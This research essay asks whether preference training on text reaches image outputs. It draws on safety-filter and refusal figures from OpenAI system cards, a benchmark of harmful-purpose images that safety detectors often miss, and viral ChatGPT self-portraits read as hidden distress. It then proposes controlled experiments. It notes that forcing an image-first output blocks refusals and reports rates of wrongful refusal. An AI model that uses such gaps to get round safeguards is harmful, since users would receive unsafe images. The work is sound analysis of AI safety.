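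The format of the reply can also prevent a refusal. In Peng and colleagues' test, Janus-Pro refused 40% of harmful text requests but no image requests, and the other open unified models refused no image requests either. They attribute this to a separate image-generation process that makes refusing structurally difficult. If the software makes a model begin with image tokens, the model can't write a refusal first. Janus-Pro could refuse in the feet experiment because it was allowed to write text before generating an image.

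OpenAI's system cards partly separate the model's effect on safety from that of the filters. For GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI tested the filters alone and then together with the chat model's refusals, which it attributes to post-training. The "safe" columns give the share of results that didn't break policy, and the "not over-refused" columns give the share in which the system didn't refuse an acceptable request.

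| Source of the prompts | Safe, filters only | Safe, with chat refusals | Not over-refused, filters only | Not over-refused, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers trying to break the rules | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated attempts to break the rules | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the outside testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. The effect was strongest for violent, abusive and hateful imagery, where unsafe results fell from 8.6% to 4.8% and wrongful refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. Refusal is the crudest way to control images through text, because it blocks many harmless images along with the harmful ones.

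These figures probably understate the effect of the chat model's training, because the comparison attributes a block entirely to the filter even when the chat model would also have stopped the request. OpenAI didn't publish results for the chat model alone, or for the image generator with neither protection, so the addendum doesn't show how often GPT-4o would have drawn something harmful without them.

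The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, comes closer. OpenAI used prompts that it had designed to produce rule-breaking images, so the results don't represent ordinary use. These are some of the figures for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the release's two models:

| Prompts | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
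| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

The image model gave a safe picture for only about a tenth of the sexual prompts, but the filters blocked so many of the unsafe ones that fewer would have reached users than in the average category. Prompts about wrongdoing gave safe pictures far more often, but the filters missed a larger share of the unsafe ones, so users would have seen more than five times as many unsafe pictures as from sexual prompts. An outside benchmark that tests the finished product measures what reaches users (the last column), which can rank the categories very differently from a test of the image model alone.

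The blocked column is hard to interpret because OpenAI's safety system can stop a request before any drawing starts, and the card doesn't separate those cases from finished pictures that the monitor rejected. Without the filters, at most about 23% of all the prompts and 90% of the sexual ones would have produced an unsafe picture. The true figures could be lower because some blocked prompts might have led to harmless images. The card for Images 2.0, which compares instant and thinking modes, is more useful here because it counts the rule-breaking pictures the system drew.

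The safe pictures from 77% of prompts aren't clear evidence of preference training either. OpenAI also uses classifiers to reduce harmful material, including explicit images, in its training data. A model that saw few examples of something in training may draw it badly or not at all, whatever preferences it learned later.

Filters also work best on the harms their developers had in mind. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 image generators on 669 requests for pictures that are harmful because of what they help someone do, such as a forged record or a diagram of a dangerous procedure. The generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, but 94.6% of the pictures it did produce scored above 4 out of 5 for how fully they fulfilled the harmful purpose. By contrast, in OpenAI's own test of Images 2.0, only 1.64% of prompts led to an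 unsafe picture reaching the user. The two tests used different prompts and rules, which is enough to move the measured rate of harmful pictures from under 2% to around 90%.

Five dedicated safety detectors each caught between 1.6% and 44% of a sample of 500 of these pictures. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% when asked to judge each image against a general safety policy. When Zhu and colleagues had it check separately for each way an image could be used to cause harm, it caught 90.8%, with no false alarms on 200 harmless images.

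Zhu and colleagues report refusal rates for images but no matching rates for text, so their results can't show whether images break safety rules more often. But the images are full of labels, instructions and official-looking wording, much of which a chat model might decline to write. If safety training on text carried over to images, it would likely show up here. The low refusal rates suggest that little of it did, unless the image models never had that training.

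## What self-portraits and drawn feelings show about training

People also compare ChatGPT's pictures with its text when the subject is ChatGPT itself. Within days of the release of GPT-4o's image generator, Byron (2025, *Using OpenAI's new GPT-4o Image Generation feature to gain insight*) asked for a self-portrait to find out how ChatGPT sees itself. By January 2026, users were asking it to draw how they had treated it, as Carrigan (2026, *Ask ChatGPT to generate an image of how you have treated it*) did on his blog. In December, Barlow (2026, *I tried the viral ChatGPT selfie prompt that’s taken Reddit by storm*) tried a prompt that asks for a selfie.

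When a user asked ChatGPT for its "raw feelings" about RLHF, it drew something that looked like pain. Some people treat pictures like this as a less filtered view of the model than its text, because they think it learned to sound content in writing but not in pictures. We could learn about training from these pictures whether or not a language model feels anything.

### What ChatGPT learns to write about its feelings

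OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, states that the assistant "should not pretend to be human or have feelings". If asked about its feelings, the assistant can answer that it cares about human well-being, or even that it "loves humanity". If asked whether it is conscious, it should treat the question as unresolved, and either a flat yes or a flat no counts as a violation.

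In one example, a user who is feeling sad asks how the assistant is doing. The assistant may start its reply with "I'm chugging along as always." It shouldn't joke that cosmic rays are getting it down, because that would be pretending to have feelings, and it shouldn't stiffly reply that it is a language model and has no feelings.

OpenAI trains its models to follow these rules, though it acknowledges that they don't yet do so fully. In a 2026 post, OpenAI calls the document a target that it can "train toward". *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post by an OpenAI employee, partly explains the rules by arguing that a chatbot with a fictional backstory or a fear of death would invite unhealthy dependence and confusion.

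In a forum post, Diacoumis welcomed a revision of OpenAI's rules that replaced a categorical denial of consciousness with an expression of uncertainty. OpenAI calls the recommended answer "a practical choice" and says it is simple to remove for research. The summaries of two later updates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no further change to the rules on feelings. If OpenAI can switch the written answer from "no" to "I'm not sure" by changing a training target, the answer is poor evidence of what the model would have written without that training.

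This pressure may not have applied to pictures. The published rewards for image models would probably give similar scores to a picture of a pained robot and a picture of a happy one, and the experiments on modal aphasia suggest that pictures can contain things the text doesn't. So if OpenAI trained ChatGPT to write calmly about itself and nobody scored its drawings, the drawings might show a tendency that no longer appears in the text.

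This is a reasonable argument that the pictures have had less training, but that doesn't make them more truthful. A gloomy picture may imitate the many gloomy stories about AI, whatever the model's own tendencies are.

RLHF may have shaped the pictures too, through text that the chat model writes. The *Model Spec* gives image generation as an example of a tool that the assistant calls, so the chat model may itself write the prompt for "a weeping robot in chains".

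The chat model might not be breaking its rules by writing that prompt. OpenAI tells the assistant to go along with role-play and creative work, and doesn't count invention as lying when the user has no reason to expect the truth. A request to draw a feeling looks a lot like a creative request. The contrast users notice may therefore be between answering a question and making something up, in which case a poem about ChatGPT's feelings could be as gloomy as the picture.

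### Changing one word

One user of the free version of ChatGPT tested the "raw feelings" prompt by changing its wording and its subject. These were the user's impressions of the pictures:

| Subject | "Raw feelings" | "Unfiltered feelings" | "Feelings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | Very bad | — | Much better |
| RLHF | Very bad | Bad | Slightly bad |
| Talking to users | Very bad | Bad | Great |
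| Spatulas | Very bad | Bad | Great |
| Wayne Rooney | Unclear | — | Unclear, but a little happier |
| A beautiful summer's day | Great | — | — |

(Rooney, the former England footballer, was hard to judge because he used to make much the same face after scoring.)

The spatula pictures give the strongest reason to doubt that the pictures reveal something about RLHF, because they suggest that a model with no hidden tendency to depict RLHF as painful would often draw a pained picture anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with the tendency would draw one 90% of the time, and that a model without it would do so 80% of the time because it responds this way to "raw feelings" about almost anything. Someone who thought the two equally likely should then raise their probability that the model has the tendency only from 50% to about 53% on seeing a pained picture (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)). If a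 model without the tendency drew pained pictures only 10% of the time, the same picture would raise that probability to 90%.

The user first suspected that the word "raw" had caused the pained pictures, because it can also mean sore. But "unfiltered", which doesn't have that meaning, gave equally pained pictures, and "true" gave very negative ones in a further test. The user took the pictures more seriously once that explanation had failed.

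Others replied that asking for the "unfiltered" version implies that there is something bad to uncover, because people filter their feelings mostly to hide the unpleasant ones. "True" carries a weaker hint of the same thing, as when someone asks how a friend really feels. This explanation seems better because it accounts for the spatulas. It can also account for the summer's day if "beautiful" in the prompt outweighed the hint.

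The tests don't rule out that the model has a general gloominess that RLHF covers up and that the word "raw" brings out whatever the subject. But the prompt's wording alone predicts nearly all the same pictures.

When the prompt asked for plain "feelings", the pictures about spatulas and conversations with users were positive, while those about RLHF were still slightly negative. Another user, who had earlier treated the pained pictures as evidence, got broadly the same results and largely gave up that view. This user thought the remaining negativity might come from pretraining text that associates RLHF with coercion. A model could learn that association by reading about RLHF, even if it was never trained with RLHF.

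When the prompt used the plain word "feelings", ChatGPT drew a cheerful picture of talking to users, which fits the warm manner that OpenAI wants in its text. Some of that manner may have carried over to the picture, or a happy scene may just be the usual way to illustrate the word. The pained and cheerful pictures came from the same system with one word changed, so calling the pained one sincere and the cheerful one a mask assumes the conclusion.

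Another reply compared the pictures to stereotypes about children's feelings. Its writer had learned from popular culture that children hate broccoli and fear the dentist, but had found both fine as a child. When the writer asked ChatGPT to show children's feelings about broccoli, it drew a boy with a pained expression saying "YUCK!" For the dentist, it drew the same boy saying "NO!"

Many real children dislike broccoli, so the drawing isn't exactly wrong. But ChatGPT would draw that boy whatever any particular child felt, because cartoons show the subject that way. A robot in pain may be the equivalent for RLHF. The comparison shows that convention would be enough to produce the robot, but doesn't prove that it did.

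Models can also produce disturbing images when the prompt doesn't mention their feelings. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, found that both models produced unsettling images when asked to restore a picture that the user hadn't attached, possibly because people usually restore old, damaged photographs, so a model without a picture invents one like that.

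### The same man in every style

Self-portraits are harder to dismiss as a reaction to one loaded word, because at least one set of them was consistent across styles. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Sees Itself as a Smiling Brown-Haired White Man* reports that the AI researcher Daniel Paleka asked GPT-4o to draw itself as a human in a manga, in a comic book and on a tarot card. The model drew much the same bearded white man with brown hair and glasses in each style.

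Paleka suggested several explanations. OpenAI might have chosen a default person to stop the model from drawing real people. The portrait might be an inside joke based on a particular person. Or the man might have come from the training data. Preference training could also explain him, since raters may like a friendly, unremarkable face.

The consistency of the portraits doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Suppose that 95% of a model's self-portraits show the bearded man. The model may have learned that share from its training pictures. Or it may have started at 50% and drawn him more often after preference training, because he scored higher than the alternatives. In the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, a lead of about 2.9 points is enough to raise his share from 50% to 95% if β is 1. Or OpenAI may have instructed the chat model to describe him. The finished portraits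 would look the same in every case, so a researcher would need to see the written prompts, or the model's portraits from before each stage of training.

GPT-4o was also consistent when it drew other people. In OpenAI's bias tests, most of the people it drew were men, and many prompts produced only one gender, so one would expect its self-portrait to be male too. If the default person is meant to protect real people, it should also appear in those other pictures, because a model can copy a real face there too.

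The conversation may have added to the resemblance. OpenAI said in its launch post that GPT-4o uses the text and images already in a chat to keep a character looking the same across pictures. If Paleka made the portraits in a single chat, which Gizmodo doesn't specify, the first could have served as a reference for the others.

Without the instruction to be human, the portraits vary much more. Alex Cranz, an editor at Gizmodo, asked ChatGPT how it would conceive of itself. It described a "glowing, ever-shifting entity made of flowing data streams", then drew a picture that the article compares to a sleep demon with Wall-E's eyes. The article's writer asked the same thing and got a description of a mirror and collaborator, "part library, part conversational partner", and a different picture. The pictures may have differed because the descriptions did, which would be the written-text route.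 The differences are hard to reconcile with a single fixed self-image that only pictures reveal.

Cranz's answer also included a "warm, approachable presence". When Byron asked ChatGPT to explain her self-portrait, the first reason it gave was that the look was friendly and approachable. OpenAI also uses "approachable" to describe the style it wants in ChatGPT's text, both in the *Model Spec* and in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*. These portraits may therefore reflect the personality that OpenAI trains into the text more than anything the text conceals.

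That is weak evidence, because most designers would want a mascot to look approachable. ChatGPT also gave Byron its reasons after the picture was finished. Those reasons are themselves text from a model trained to give agreeable answers, and they may describe the picture without having influenced it.

### Few pictures, often chosen

There seems to be no systematic study of ChatGPT's self-portraits or drawn feelings, despite more than a year and a half of viral prompts. The nearest thing is a collection of ChatGPT's pictures of its users rather than of itself. For *ChatGPT made pictures of 1,125 people at work*, Snyder received pictures from over 1,500 people who had asked ChatGPT to show them at work based on what it knew about them. Snyder left out pictures made with other tools and those sent without ChatGPT's explanation of its assumptions. Most posts about self-portraits don't preserve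 that much information. The collection still depends on who chose to send a picture.

Small samples can mislead by chance. If someone makes five pictures from the same prompt and all five look pained, the true rate could still be as low as 55%, since a model with that rate would produce five pained pictures out of five about 5% of the time. A comparison between two wordings, with one or two pictures each, can easily rank them in the wrong order.

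People also choose which pictures to share. Carrigan called the result of his first request "utterly generic", and a generic picture is unlikely to go viral. Even OpenAI picked some of its launch pictures from several attempts. If ChatGPT draws something disturbing 10% of the time, a user who makes eight pictures has a 57% chance of getting at least one disturbing picture to post.

A user's history with ChatGPT can also affect the picture. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Based on what you know about me, draw a picture*, one user reported that GPT-4o didn't seem to use its saved memories when drawing, so they had it print everything it knew about them in the chat before asking for the picture. If that is right, the memories affected the picture through written text. Someone who often discusses AI suffering with ChatGPT may get a sadder self-portrait than someone who uses it for recipes. People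 who ask how it feels about RLHF are probably more likely to have had such discussions.

Motoki and colleagues included the prompt that the chat model wrote in their study of political bias, but few people who share these pictures do. Without it, nobody can tell whether the chat model wrote a prompt for a suffering robot or the image model added the suffering.

The system behind the pictures also keeps changing. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so nobody can repeat Paleka's test there with the same model. A month earlier, it had changed GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model's default personality more conversational. A change like that could make ChatGPT's self-portraits friendlier without any training.

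## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

People who share ChatGPT's self-portraits can't compare them with what the same model drew before RLHF. Researchers could make that comparison with an open model by training several copies in different ways and measuring what each one writes and draws.

### Four copies of one model

Suppose researchers test gloominess, using a reward that favours cheerful outputs over gloomy ones. One copy of the model gets this preference training on written answers only, another on images only, a third on both, and a fourth on neither. The researchers then count how often each copy produces gloomy text and gloomy pictures in response to new requests.

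| Explanation | Neither | Text only | Images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on text barely reaches images | Original rates | Text less gloomy, images about the same | Images less gloomy, text about the same | Both less gloomy; images like those of the images-only copy |
| Images change mainly through direct training | Original rates | Text less gloomy, images change little | Images much less gloomy | Both less gloomy; images like those of the images-only copy |
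| Text training changes the prompt or plan | Original rates | Text less gloomy; images too, if the model writes first | Images less gloomy | Both less gloomy; images least gloomy if the model writes first |
| Text training changes shared weights | Original rates | Text and images less gloomy, even if the model draws at once | Images less gloomy, perhaps text too | Both less gloomy; images least gloomy of all |

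The text-only copy matters most, because the explanations' predictions differ most for its images. The first two rows are nearly identical because both views can be true at once. The experiment can show that direct training changes a trait, but not whether OpenAI has used such training.

The copy with no preference training also helps to interpret self-portraits. If it draws RLHF as a robot in chains, preference training isn't necessary to produce that picture. Researchers could also control what the model learns in pretraining. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes synthetic training data in which researchers can insert or remove single concepts. They could invent a machine, describe it as miserable in the training stories, leave it out of the training images, and then ask the model to draw it.

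Further training of any kind can make a model worse at drawing, so the "neither" copy should be trained on comparisons unrelated to mood, for the same number of updates as the other copies. Bai and colleagues also kept the number of updates equal when they compared training targets for BAGEL.

Training only on images is difficult if the model writes before it draws. In *UniGRPO* (2026), a single score for the finished picture trains both the written reasoning and the image, so an improvement could come from either. *From "What" to "How"* (2026) describes a version of GRPO with separate advantages for the reasoning and the image tokens. Setting the reasoning advantage to zero would apply the reward only to the image tokens. The model's writing might still change because text and images share weights, but the experiment would then measure that change as a side effect.

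Researchers should allow for transfer being stronger in one direction than the other. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) summarises controlled studies in which training on image understanding improved image generation, but training on image generation didn't reliably improve understanding. Zeng and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they steered models with internal vectors. On average, text vectors steered pictures about as well as picture vectors did, but picture vectors had only 68% of the effect of text vectors on writing. For emotion, the figure was 95% in both directions, so the imbalance depends on the trait.

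### Which models would work

The experiment needs a model whose weights researchers can change, a version from before the preference training, and a way to insert text into a reply and make the model draw from it, so researchers can't use ChatGPT.

| Model | Weights for text and images | What researchers can start from |
|---|---|---|
| UniAR, Emu3.5, Liquid | Shared | Open weights, to which they would add the preference training |
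| Janus-Pro | Shared language backbone | Open weights, to which they would add the preference training |
| SenseNova-U1.5 | Separate, linked by attention | Checkpoints from before and after preference training on images |
| Apertus 1.5 | Produces text only | Checkpoints from each stage, and the preference data |

UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid are the best candidates for testing the shared-weight route. UniAR's image tokens come from an encoder trained to match pictures with language, while those of Emu3.5 and Liquid are trained to reconstruct pixels. Text training might therefore affect UniAR's images more easily, so it would be worth running the experiment on at least two of these models.

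SenseNova-U1.5 already provides two of the four copies. According to *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), its developers used reinforcement learning to train four specialist versions, for attractive pictures, lettering, infographics and image editing. They then trained one model to imitate all four, with the weights for text and image understanding frozen. DiffSynth-Studio's *SenseNova U1*, a guide to running the models, lists the checkpoint from before these stages for experiments on what they contributed. SenseNova has released a similar pair for each of two sizes of the earlier SenseNova-U1.

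If the final model started from that earlier checkpoint, as seems likely, both versions should write the same things before drawing. Any difference between their pictures would then come from the image weights. Comparing the pictures would be an easy way to test whether rewarding attractive pictures also makes self-portraits more cheerful. But the pair can't show what text training does, because the preference training was all on images. The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with the same limitation, since its developers fine-tuned and post-trained it only for image generation.

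*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from a group of Swiss universities and research centres, released with its preference pairs and its weights from before and after preference training. The 8-billion-parameter version has separate checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO. The model takes in images as tokens, but its output layer covers only text, so it can't make images and can't be used to test how preference training changes them.

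Researchers could use the Apertus preference pairs to train a model that can draw. They could also teach the checkpoints from before and after DPO to draw on the same pictures and compare the results. This second experiment would test whether preference training on text still affects a model that learns to draw afterwards, which is a slightly different question. The answer would matter for ChatGPT if its image model began as a copy of a chat model that had already gone through RLHF.

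### Holding the written text fixed

If the text-only copy draws fewer gloomy pictures, the cause could be the text it writes before each picture or the weights it draws with. Researchers can separate the two by making the copy draw from the text that the original model wrote before each picture.

Let R(i, j) be the share of pictures with the trait when version i draws and version j writes the text, where 0 is the model before training and 1 is the model after it. In terms of the two factors from the chain rule,

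R(i, j) = Σ pⱼ(text | request) × pᵢ(trait | request, text)

with the sum over everything the model might write. Here is an invented example:

| Who draws | Who writes the text | Pictures with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original model | 60% |
| Trained model | Original model | 45% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 20% |

The trait falls by 40 points in total. The first 15 points come through the shared weights, because only the model doing the drawing has changed. The other 25 come through the written text.

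This split can depend on the order of the swaps. Suppose researchers swap in the original model's text first, which lowers the rate of the trait from 60% to 30%, and then swap in its weights, which lowers the rate to 20%. The text now accounts for 30 points and the shared weights for 10. This could happen if a prompt for "a smiling robot" leaves little for the weights to change. Researchers should therefore report all four combinations of text and weights. If they want a single split, they can average the two orders, which gives 27.5 points for the text and 12.5 for the weights.

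The text can also hide any effect of the shared weights. If the original model wrote "a weeping robot", both versions will probably draw one, so it would help to have a separate analysis of texts that leave the mood open. The trained model may also draw oddly from text it would never have written itself. Researchers could estimate the size of this effect by swapping texts between two copies that had the same training with different random seeds. If a copy refuses to draw, they should count the refusal separately, since there is no picture to judge.

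### How many pictures

For a test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size), the number of pictures per condition is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The fall from 60% to 45% needs about 170 pictures per condition, and the fall from 45% to 20% needs about 51. A fall of only five points, from 60% to 55%, would need about 1,530.

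In this example, 170 pictures per condition are enough to detect the 15-point fall, but the margin of error is about 10 points either way. To show that the written text matters more than the shared weights (25 points against 15), researchers would need about 1,100 pictures per condition.

These figures also assume the pictures are independent, but pictures from the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If the researchers draw 20 pictures per prompt and the correlation between them is 0.2, they need 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as many pictures, or about 820 instead of 170. Using more prompts with fewer pictures each would reduce the total needed.

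More pictures can't make up for too few training runs. Aerni and colleagues got very different refusal rates from three runs of the same safety training. A thousand pictures from one trained copy would give a precise measurement of that copy, but little evidence of what the training usually does.

### The same request in words and in pictures

A direct answer about feelings isn't comparable to an invented scene, so a fairer test would ask the model to draw a scene that expresses its feelings about RLHF and, in a separate conversation, to describe such a scene in writing. If the descriptions are as gloomy as the pictures, we don't need to assume that training affected the two outputs differently.

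Researchers should also make the same requests about neutral topics such as spatulas, which produced pained pictures in the tests of "raw feelings". If text-only training makes pictures about spatulas more cheerful by the same amount as pictures about RLHF, it has changed the model's general mood rather than anything specific to RLHF.

Tests on a commercial product need more precautions. Each request should go into a new chat with memory and custom instructions turned off. Researchers should save any prompt the chat model writes and record separately whether the chat model declined, a filter blocked the request, or a filter rejected the finished picture. In an open model, they can leave out the filters.

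Raters shouldn't know which copy produced an output. Zeng and colleagues showed their AI judge the steered and unsteered outputs in random order. They also chose at random whether to ask, for example, which output was happier or which was sadder, so always picking the first output would give no advantage. The judge agreed with people reasonably well but not closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so a study of subtle moods would still need some human ratings.

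Even a blind judge may be stricter with pictures than with text, as the *UniSAFE* judges seem to have been. Comparing how much each output changed after training is therefore safer than comparing the raw rates for pictures and text.

Running the same requests on every copy also allows a paired test, such as the exact McNemar test OpenAI used to compare Images 2.5 with Images 2.0. This test counts only the requests whose outcome differs between the two models. Suppose 40 requests give gloomy pictures only before training and 20 only after it. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

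OpenAI made 54 such comparisons across its nine policy categories and didn't adjust for their number. About three could look significant by chance even if nothing had changed. Researchers studying several traits should therefore choose their main comparison in advance.

### Answers written inside images

OpenAI's test for dangerous biological and cyber knowledge offers another way to compare text and images. The testers grade answers written inside images by the same criteria as text answers, so drawing style can't affect the grade unless it makes the answer illegible.

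OpenAI reports that neither Images 2.5 model reached its "High" threshold in biology or cybersecurity, but it doesn't publish the scores. It applies the safeguards for a High model in biology as a precaution. Without the scores, or a language model's results on the same questions, we can't tell how much knowledge doesn't make it into the pictures. We also can't rule out from the system card that a chat model helped with the answers before the image model drew them.

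The method could work for attitudes too. Researchers could ask a model about RLHF and have it answer in ordinary text, in writing inside an image, and in a picture without words. If the writing inside the image is as calm as the ordinary text but the wordless picture is gloomy, the difference probably comes from illustrating a feeling rather than stating it. If both images are gloomy, producing image tokens may itself weaken the effects of text training. The model would have to draw before writing any text, because otherwise it might copy its usual calm answer into the image.

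Poor lettering is the main obstacle, since a misspelled answer could look like a changed attitude. A copying task would measure the problem. The developers of SenseNova-U1.5 score lettering by running text recognition on the picture and calculating

R = Σ min(g, o) / Σ max(g, o)

where g is the number of times a word should appear and o is the number of times it does appear. If the model should write "I feel fine today" and writes "I feel fin today", three words match out of five different words, so R is 0.6. Researchers could leave out models that do badly at copying, which would probably exclude BAGEL.

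### What internal measurements could add

Pictures show whether a trait changed, and internal measurements could help explain why. Researchers could find a direction v for gloominess from pairs of sentences, as Zeng and colleagues did for emotion, and measure how far text-only training moves the model's average internal state h along it:

s = (h after − h before) · v

Researchers would calculate s once for text tokens and once for image tokens. They would give both versions of the model the same text and pictures, so any difference would come from the weights. If s is large for text and near zero for images, the training has probably taught the model something specific to writing. If s is large for both, the training has moved a direction that writing and drawing share.

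The next step would be to subtract that shift while the trained model draws pictures from the old text. In the invented example, if this raised the share of pictures with the trait from 45% back to nearly 60%, the shift would explain most of the shared-weight effect. This would be stronger evidence than measuring the shift alone, because it would show that removing the shift changes the pictures.

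A large internal change may have little effect on what a model draws. Gao and colleagues found that editing a fact shifted the direction of the language model's output by 0.139 in BLIP3o and only 0.003 in Ovis-U1, where 0 means no change. Yet BLIP3o's pictures showed the new fact less than a fifth of the time. Ovis-U1's pictures showed it even less often, but when the models explained the fact before drawing, Ovis-U1's pictures showed it more often than BLIP3o's.

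A low cosine similarity between text and image directions also wouldn't prove that text training can't affect the images. In UniAR's middle layers, size vectors from text were almost unrelated to those from pictures. But across Zeng and colleagues' three models, text vectors changed the size of things in pictures at least as well as picture vectors did.

### Tests that come close

Gao and colleagues' experiments come closest to the fixed-text test, because they compared pictures an edited model drew immediately with pictures it drew after writing an explanation.

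They didn't have the unedited model draw from the edited model's explanation. That test would show how much the text can affect the image without any change to the weights. Their instructions also asked the model to recall the relevant fact, which it might not have mentioned otherwise. They edited individual facts, which may transfer differently from a mood or a habit of refusing.

The other studies that come close each fall short for a different reason. Aerni and colleagues trained refusals through imitation instead of preference training. Bai and colleagues compared four versions of BAGEL but relied on simple rules, not people, for most of the worse captions. ULM-R1's training rewarded text and images together.

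An experiment on an open model could show what text-only preference training can do, but not what happened in ChatGPT. Finding that out would require OpenAI to disclose whether its image model began as a copy of a chat model that had already been through RLHF, and whether people or reward models scored finished pictures and, if so, for which traits.

OpenAI could report the result of a text swap without releasing any weights. It could run its chat and image models from before and after a round of preference training in all four combinations, with the filters off, and publish how often a few traits appear in the images from each combination. Publishing the prompts the chat model wrote would let outsiders check how much of the change was already in the text.
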